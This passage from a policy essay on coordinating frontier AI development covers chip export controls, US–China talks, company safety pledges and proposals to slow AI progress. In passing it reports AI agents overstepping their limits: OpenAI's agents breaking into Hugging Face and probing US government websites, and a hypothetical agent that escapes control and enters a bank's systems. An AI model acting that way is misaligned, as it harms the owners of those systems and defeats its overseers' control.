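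Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking whether a state's rules met agreed standards and whether the state enforced them. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them. Under this scheme, diffusion adds parties to the international agreement only when it reaches new countries. If a country's AI companies go from five to fifty, its regulator has more work, but the number of parties stays the same.

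Both schemes depend on a difference in treatment between members and outsiders. In the worked case from the theory of clubs, joining cost a party 1.5 and the club could withhold chips worth 2, so every party joined. That assumed that members always get chips and outsiders never do. If a member gets them with probability *p* and an outsider with probability *q*, joining pays only when

2 × (*p* − *q*) > 1.5,

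so the gap between the two probabilities has to exceed 0.75. At 95 per cent for members and 10 per cent for outsiders, the club still works. If members come to think there is one chance in four that the supplier will cut them off anyway, the gap falls to 0.65 and they do better outside. Smuggling raises *q*, while unpredictable politics in the supplying country lowers *p*.

### Three exporters

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

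If the United States alone restricted exports of chipmaking tools, its toolmakers risked losing customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September, and the United States tightened its own that October with BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Aligning the three countries took most of a year, even though Japan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence.

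The controls slowed China but did not stop it. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and Chinese manufacturers responded by buying older ones. These use light of a longer wavelength, so a factory has to print the finest layers in several passes. Huawei still got advanced chips this way, though the process is slower and wastes more chips.

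By autumn 2026 the United States wanted to close this gap. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, and could cost the company up to $9 billion in sales. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, which earns roughly 30 per cent of its revenue in China. The number of exporters had not changed since 2023, but the United States was now asking the Netherlands to give up more, much as Nordhaus's climate club asked more of its members when he raised its target price.

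### American chips in China

Sales of finished chips to China are a better test of conditional supply, because the United States has tried both blocking and allowing them. Until late 2025, it normally refused export licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. In December 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications case by case.

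Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for shipping H200 chips to China. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and exports could not reduce production capacity for Americans. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. Eligible chips also faced a 25 per cent tariff. None of these conditions concerned how safely the buyers would develop AI.

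By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). The companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

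EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", so the approved chips have not necessarily been delivered. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company did not explain why.

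Beijing's restrictions are a problem for any chip club, because a threat to withhold something has little force if the other side has already decided to do without it. China may have been bargaining, or it may have concluded that American supply was too unreliable to build an industry on. Either way, repeated use of the chokepoint had given China a reason to find alternatives, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

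### The remote access rule

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead of importing them. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

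The rule gives the United States some information that a chip seller normally lacks about who uses its chips and how. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

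The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

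This rule is the closest anyone has come to the enforcement half of Belfield's scheme. It applies worldwide and requires reports, and defectors risk losing future chips. But it classifies customers by headquarters location. A Chinese developer cannot qualify for chips by submitting to inspection or passing a safety test, so the rule gives it no reason to do either.

The rule may not last, either. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and so fell outside its control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, apparently assuming it did not already have it. The same rule withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allies had protested against that system,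 and the United States never enforced it.

Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's access would then depend on the age of the chip, not on anything China did. A chip club would require the United States to be able to refuse chips to a large country and to credibly promise them in return for restraint. Since 2022, the United States has shown that it can do the first, at least in part, but it has not yet shown that it can do the second.

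### When the gatekeeper is also racing

The four highest-scoring developers in the table are American, and the US government has more control over chips than any other government. Any safety condition it attached to chips would also slow American companies' competitors, so the other parties would have good reason to doubt its motives. They would also want to know who would cut off the United States' access to chips if it broke the agreement.

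In principle, the countries that supply the United States could hold it to an agreement. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each control something that American developers need. If the agreement required all four to stop supplying any party that an independent inspectorate found in violation, even the United States, as the leader, would have something to lose. In practice, most of these governments rely on American military protection, so Taiwan, for example, seems very unlikely to cut off the United States over a training run. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal claim over where they go.

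China is more likely to act as a counterweight. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment and many weapons, and in 2025 it used export controls on them to put pressure on Washington. The United States and China could exchange promises of supply because each could retaliate if the other broke its promise, much as players in a repeated game can punish defection. But everyone else would depend on what the two powers agreed. The bargain would also encourage both to stockpile, which would weaken the threats it relied on.

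### What chips cannot control

Export controls do nothing about a model that is already public. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

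A club could supply chips only to developers that agree not to publish the weights of models above a certain capability. Since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data, this would work only with China's consent. Without that consent, restricting the chip supply could still limit how many copies of a published model someone can run and slow the training of the next one.

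Training a capable model also takes less computing power than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6 per cent of the 10²⁶ that Belfield describes as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Yet the model scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which was released six months earlier and which Epoch AI guesses took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 86 times as many. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved computing power by learning from other companies' models. But even if the true ratio is a tenth of that, a limit set by computing power can miss a model as capable as those it covers.

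The new remote access rule has a similar weakness. If each rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 750 chips would take more than ten years, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training on the largest scale. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take between seven and eight months. The rule would slow such a run, but a company willing to wait could complete it without anyone needing a licence.

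How quickly efficiency gains weaken a chokepoint depends on what the agreement is trying to prevent. If the danger comes from whoever has the most capable system, controls may keep working for a long time, because the leaders also benefit from efficiency and still need more chips than anyone else. If the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen, controls only delay it. Suppose training a system with that capability takes 100,000 chips today, and inspectors cannot reliably find clusters of fewer than 1,000. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett collected, a factor of 3 a year, the training run would become too small to detect reliably in a little over four years. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 a year, this would happen in about 13 months.

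Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### Is it feasible to limit the spread at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policies to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, are infeasible because many organisations already know how to train capable models and have published their methods. The cost of training is insignificant for a state or a rich company. As it falls, governments would have to watch ever smaller data centres, which would eventually require draconian surveillance. They add that malicious actors would ignore licensing rules.

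They also think success would be dangerous, because if only a few companies could build advanced AI, much of the economy would run on the same few models, and a flaw in one would expose everyone who used it. They would rather improve society's defences against the harm that widely available AI could do. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, recently used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers can adapt in a week but a hospital cannot.

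Their argument is convincing for fixed levels of capability. Open-weight models lag by only months, and Kimi K2.5 shows how little computing a capable model can take. The argument is less convincing about the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster of chips to run it will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Germany or Japan could pay for that once, but Abecassis and colleagues argue that no mid-sized economy could keep a programme at the frontier year after year on its own. The number of actors there could therefore stay small.

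Imperfect nonproliferation can also help an agreement. Controls that delay others by two years could give the leaders two years to slow down without losing their position. The delay would be wasted if the leaders used it to race each other.

### Merging the mid-sized economies

Abecassis and colleagues want to add a frontier developer. They call mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources "bridge powers", and argue that each has to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind by avoiding it. Open-weight models don't solve this problem, they say, because licences restrict some uses and security agencies may stop companies from publishing the best ones. They propose a joint programme instead, citing the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

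The programme would start far behind the United States, which had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, according to the blueprint. The rest of the G7 together had 79,000. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would help a great deal. The blueprint also says that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have already moved to American companies, so the programme could try to recruit the 87 but could not assume they would be available.

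The plan would replace several national projects with one, but whether that makes coordination easier depends on the level of capability. At lower levels it does, because five separate projects would mean five more makers of strong models. At the frontier, the merger would add a developer if the blueprint is right that no bridge power can get there alone. The newcomer would also start behind, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a laggard can gain from racing even when the leader holds back. Belfield's joint project would instead reduce the number of developers at the frontier, because it would include the American leaders and absorb other projects, but it would also concentrate power under American leadership.

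The merger could also change the position of the countries that control chokepoints in the supply chain. The Netherlands controls the most important machine and has no frontier developer, so it is one of the few countries that could plausibly enforce an agreement without favouring a developer of its own. South Korea and Japan are in a similar position with memory chips and chipmaking equipment. If these countries joined the programme, they would have a competitor to protect.

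On the other hand, countries that own part of a frontier developer would have something to offer in negotiations, which Abecassis and colleagues consider one of the plan's attractions. A US-China agreement made without these countries might need their machines and data centres but give them little say in its terms. A joint programme would give them a say through one representative instead of many, although its members would first have to agree on what that representative could sign. They could make this easier by writing a commitment to accept joint limits into the founding treaty, before the programme had customers or a competitive position to lose.

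## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

Control over chips could help enforce an agreement, but AI companies and governments have so far agreed to very little that would need enforcing. The table lists their main agreements up to early December 2026.

| Agreement | Parties | What they accepted | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | A statement of shared concern and a plan to keep meeting | They kept meeting |
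| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Each publishes a safety policy, and does not build or release a model whose risks exceed its own limits | 12 had published a policy by the end of 2025 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | General principles | Nothing specific to check |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary principles | Nothing specific to check |
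| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | 2 countries | Talks about AI and a way to report serious incidents | More talks in November |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | First deadlines at the end of December |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | 2 countries | Humans take part in major military decisions | No written text to check against |

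The agreements with the fewest parties are not the strongest. On paper, the most demanding promise came from 20 companies in Seoul, while the two most powerful governments have promised each other little more than to talk. But seven agreements are too few to establish a pattern, and the organisers knew roughly who would take part before they decided what to ask for. An organiser who invites 80 countries, for example, is probably not aiming for a limit on training runs.

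### Declarations with dozens of signatories

At Bletchley Park, the British government persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to declare that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries accepted no limits on what they or their companies could build. In Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government wanted the statement to include more on national security and more practical detail about global governance.

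A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration with more than 80 signatories. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary.

Large groups find it harder to agree on anything specific. If every party can strike out a clause, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to it, the clause survives 75 per cent of the time among 28 parties and 45 per cent among 80. Chatham House, a British policy institute, sees a similar danger at the United Nations, where the search for consensus can reduce an agreement to what the least willing member will accept.

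The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration with about 60 other countries, then signed the New Delhi declaration with more than 80. The content of the declarations and the politics in Washington explain this better than the number of signatories does, and either could have had the same effect in a meeting of five countries.

### Promises by companies

Under the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a policy defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks it could not keep below that point. The signatories included the main American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

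In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such a policy. Z.ai was not among them. It is harder to tell whether companies follow the policies they publish. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published full details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right. Each company also set its own limits and could revise them, so a signatory that wanted to go ahead with a dangerous model could loosen its limits instead of breaking them.

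President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has fewer members and more definite deadlines. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, and reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

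According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the White House agreed on a timetable on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for these controls are due by the end of January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have independent board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

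This is close to an ideal small group for coordinating American AI. Epoch AI scored nine developers at 146 or more in May, and all five of the American ones are members, as is the leading designer of AI chips. But the members agreed only to supervise themselves. Hiring an auditor puts a company at almost no disadvantage to a rival that doesn't, so the accord could probably survive with six members or with sixty. Its survival would therefore be weak evidence that the same six companies could agree to slow down.

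Some AI companies also cooperate without a public agreement. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. These close competitors could do this without a treaty or a new law, presumably because a safety method doesn't become less useful to its inventor when a rival adopts it.

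### Two governments

The United States and China have agreed only on limited steps, which suggests that the number of parties is not the main obstacle to coordination. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported Kratsios's warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

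Even an exchange of warnings needs clear rules. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then gets into a Chinese bank's computer systems. An official in Washington may have a few hours to decide whether to tell Beijing, knowing that a warning could embarrass the company and reveal what its agents can do. Without an agreed definition of an incident, the official can easily justify waiting. The two governments could write that definition without inspecting anything or revealing any secrets, so the difficulty of verification doesn't justify leaving it out of an agreement.

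On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that neither government included the agreement in any written statement after the talks. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*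 (2026), which draws on China's official news agency, Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that week, he had said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

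The two countries have been more careful in the past. In November 2024, both published accounts of an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower than the one Bessent described, but either government could quote it back to the other.

Having a third party involved did not prevent a written agreement in Shenzhen either. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration there that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They probably found this easy because American and Soviet leaders had used the same words in 1985, and repeating them required no change of policy.

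A written agreement matters more when little else would make the parties comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. A great power's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation. Cheating does less damage to that reputation if the promise is unwritten, because a government can deny that the promise covered what it did.

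Two parties can therefore still agree on very little. This leaves open whether a larger group would have agreed on even less.

### What a shared fear produced

If enough companies and governments fear the same disaster, an AI race can become an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it expected the others to. Events in 2026 gave them reason to be afraid. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity.

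On 12 September, a few days after that resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and agreements with rival governments. He ranked international agreements from a ban on a few dangerous uses to a full pause. The Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety.

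*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had already delayed a model on its own. Neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to a slowdown.

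The companies repeated their appeals on 30 November. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before passing the next limit. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Amodei published a second essay, whose proposals for Congress included independent audits and government power to block training or releases.

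Calls like these are weak evidence that the companies are in an assurance game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down. A company could sincerely ask for industry-wide limits and still race at full speed until it got them. The sacrifices a company makes while its rivals are free to continue are better evidence.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment.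 It may have needed to do some of this work anyway.

OpenAI also paused training on its own in September, after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). OpenAI was dealing with failures in its own systems, so it had reasons to stop even if no rival followed.

Anthropic bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. He would therefore accept a delay four to six times as long if his competitors had to accept it too, which gives a rough idea of how much difference coordination might make. The figures may exaggerate that difference, because a proposal to Congress is partly a starting point for negotiation. But they fit an assurance game, and Amodei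 is proposing a delay that his own company would also face.

The joint steps are much weaker, and none requires anyone to delay a model. The companies have shared safety work and promised to audit themselves, and the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other.

Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread without an agreement. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a safety practice, he asks that person to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This might work better with more companies, since each would compete with more rivals for the same staff.

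The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages others to race too. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. His objection is strongest for practices that require large sacrifices. A company might adopt an inexpensive test to attract researchers, but it is unlikely to give up its next model to attract them.

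### Why they have not done more

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opens by arguing that the risks depend heavily on how companies build AI, because "a sizable number of actors" can build it. If one company stopped, the others would continue. This is how the diffusion view explains why companies and governments have agreed on so little, and Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year offers some support for it.

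In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw little sense in making commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change is good evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic had presented the pledge as central to its identity and could expect criticism for abandoning it. The new policy also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not control the risks.

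But the new condition depends on Anthropic's lead, not on the number of its rivals. Anthropic would be released from a pause if it had one rival a month behind, but not if it had fifty rivals who were all three years behind. More rivals can still make a significant lead less likely, as they do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Additional companies would then matter mainly if they were close to the front.

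Competitive pressure does not always stop a company from slowing down. In November, Anthropic delayed its training although it had close rivals. It had been unwilling to promise an open-ended pause in advance, but it could accept a short one whose length it controlled.

#### Distrust between the United States and China

Chatham House blames much of the deadlock on the two leading countries. The United States has most of the biggest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it sees no reason to accept international limits. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei shares some of this distrust. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he calls a full pause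 "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

But an American slowdown might not need China's consent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back every new model for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

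These estimates are uncertain because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to follow. If those developers depend on American models less than ChinaTalk thinks, a slowdown would hurt the United States more. Still, the argument weakens the common claim that American companies cannot slow down at all until Beijing signs an agreement.

#### Profit

The profit motive would make coordination harder whether there were two companies or twenty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A leading company has less to lose from a limit that applies to everyone, since the company would keep its lead.

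David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the related accusation that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Big developers can spread the cost of an audit over one family of models, but a firm that makes many small custom models would have to pay for many audits. This is a serious objection to rules for every model, but a much weaker one to rules that apply only to the most capable models, which few companies can build. However, some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and rules for those would affect many more people.

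If the companies were asking for rules only to hurt smaller rivals, Anthropic would have had little reason to delay its own training first. But a company may want protection from both disaster and competitors, and a law that limits everyone could provide some of each.

#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A pact between AI companies to delay new models would restrict what they sell, as a cartel does, and safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work.

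Antitrust law gives companies much more freedom to share test methods or accident reports than to agree on a common pace. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, and its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic supports his claim. Antitrust law is a plausible reason the companies have not agreed on a common pace, but a weak reason for not doing more on common tests. Congress could solve the problem by setting the pace itself, because a company that slows down to obey a law is not colluding with its competitors. That may be one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

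#### Verification

A limit on progress also needs something outsiders can measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives it a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. Companies would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

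Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but it would not settle every dispute. Inspectors would have to test each model on the same secret text, since a model could have memorised a public one. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can make it much better at carrying out tasks without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

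His proposal also needs a test for when to relax the limit. Finke points out that companies with money at stake would work hard to pass such a test, whether or not their models had become safer. A precise test is easier to verify, but companies can also pass it more easily without reducing the danger. A panel of experts could use more judgement, but governments might refuse to be bound by its decisions.

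#### A test inside one country

The United States offers a way to separate these explanations, because all five of its leading developers are subject to the same government. That government can inspect data centres in Texas without China's permission, and Congress can make exceptions to antitrust law. The government can also act quickly. Parekh says that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted OpenAI's.

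Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Fear of losing to China is part of the reason, because the White House does not want to give up the American lead. Trump also seems to believe that the danger is modest. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", although he added that it had "some bad elements". The number of developers cannot explain the lack of a law, since one law would bind them all, and neither can antitrust law or the difficulty of inspecting a rival country.

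In 2026, the people who expressed the greatest fear of AI ran companies and could not impose rules on one another, and the officials who could were less afraid. Parekh notes that this may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Some of them want to go further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. But Trump could still use his veto to block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in both houses.

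Eleven weeks is also a short time for Congress to pass a law, so it may still do so.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. There are precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed a group after India's first nuclear test.

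The events of 2026 fit this view only in part. The White House accord and the US–China channel both followed a summer of alarming incidents, so even limited crises seem to have moved governments a little. But the two countries set up their channel without having come close to a war over AI, which is more foresight than Washington and Moscow showed before 1962. The view is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can say that any incident that led only to voluntary promises was not serious enough.

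A crisis could also make agreement harder. Unlike a nuclear test, an attack by an AI agent may have no obvious author. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, thousands of people could have launched it, and a government might blame a rival for a criminal's attack. Diffusion matters here even if it adds nobody to the negotiations, because it increases the number of possible suspects. Chatham House is already worried that countries cannot agree on basic facts about AI, and it sees no international body that looks ready to manage a global AI crisis.

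Governments that expect to act only after a disaster could at least prepare the agreement beforehand. Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Frightened governments could sign this quickly because they would not have to settle those conditions, the hardest part, first. He would also let a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI is about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. A signatory is more likely to need this clause if more countries can build such a data centre.
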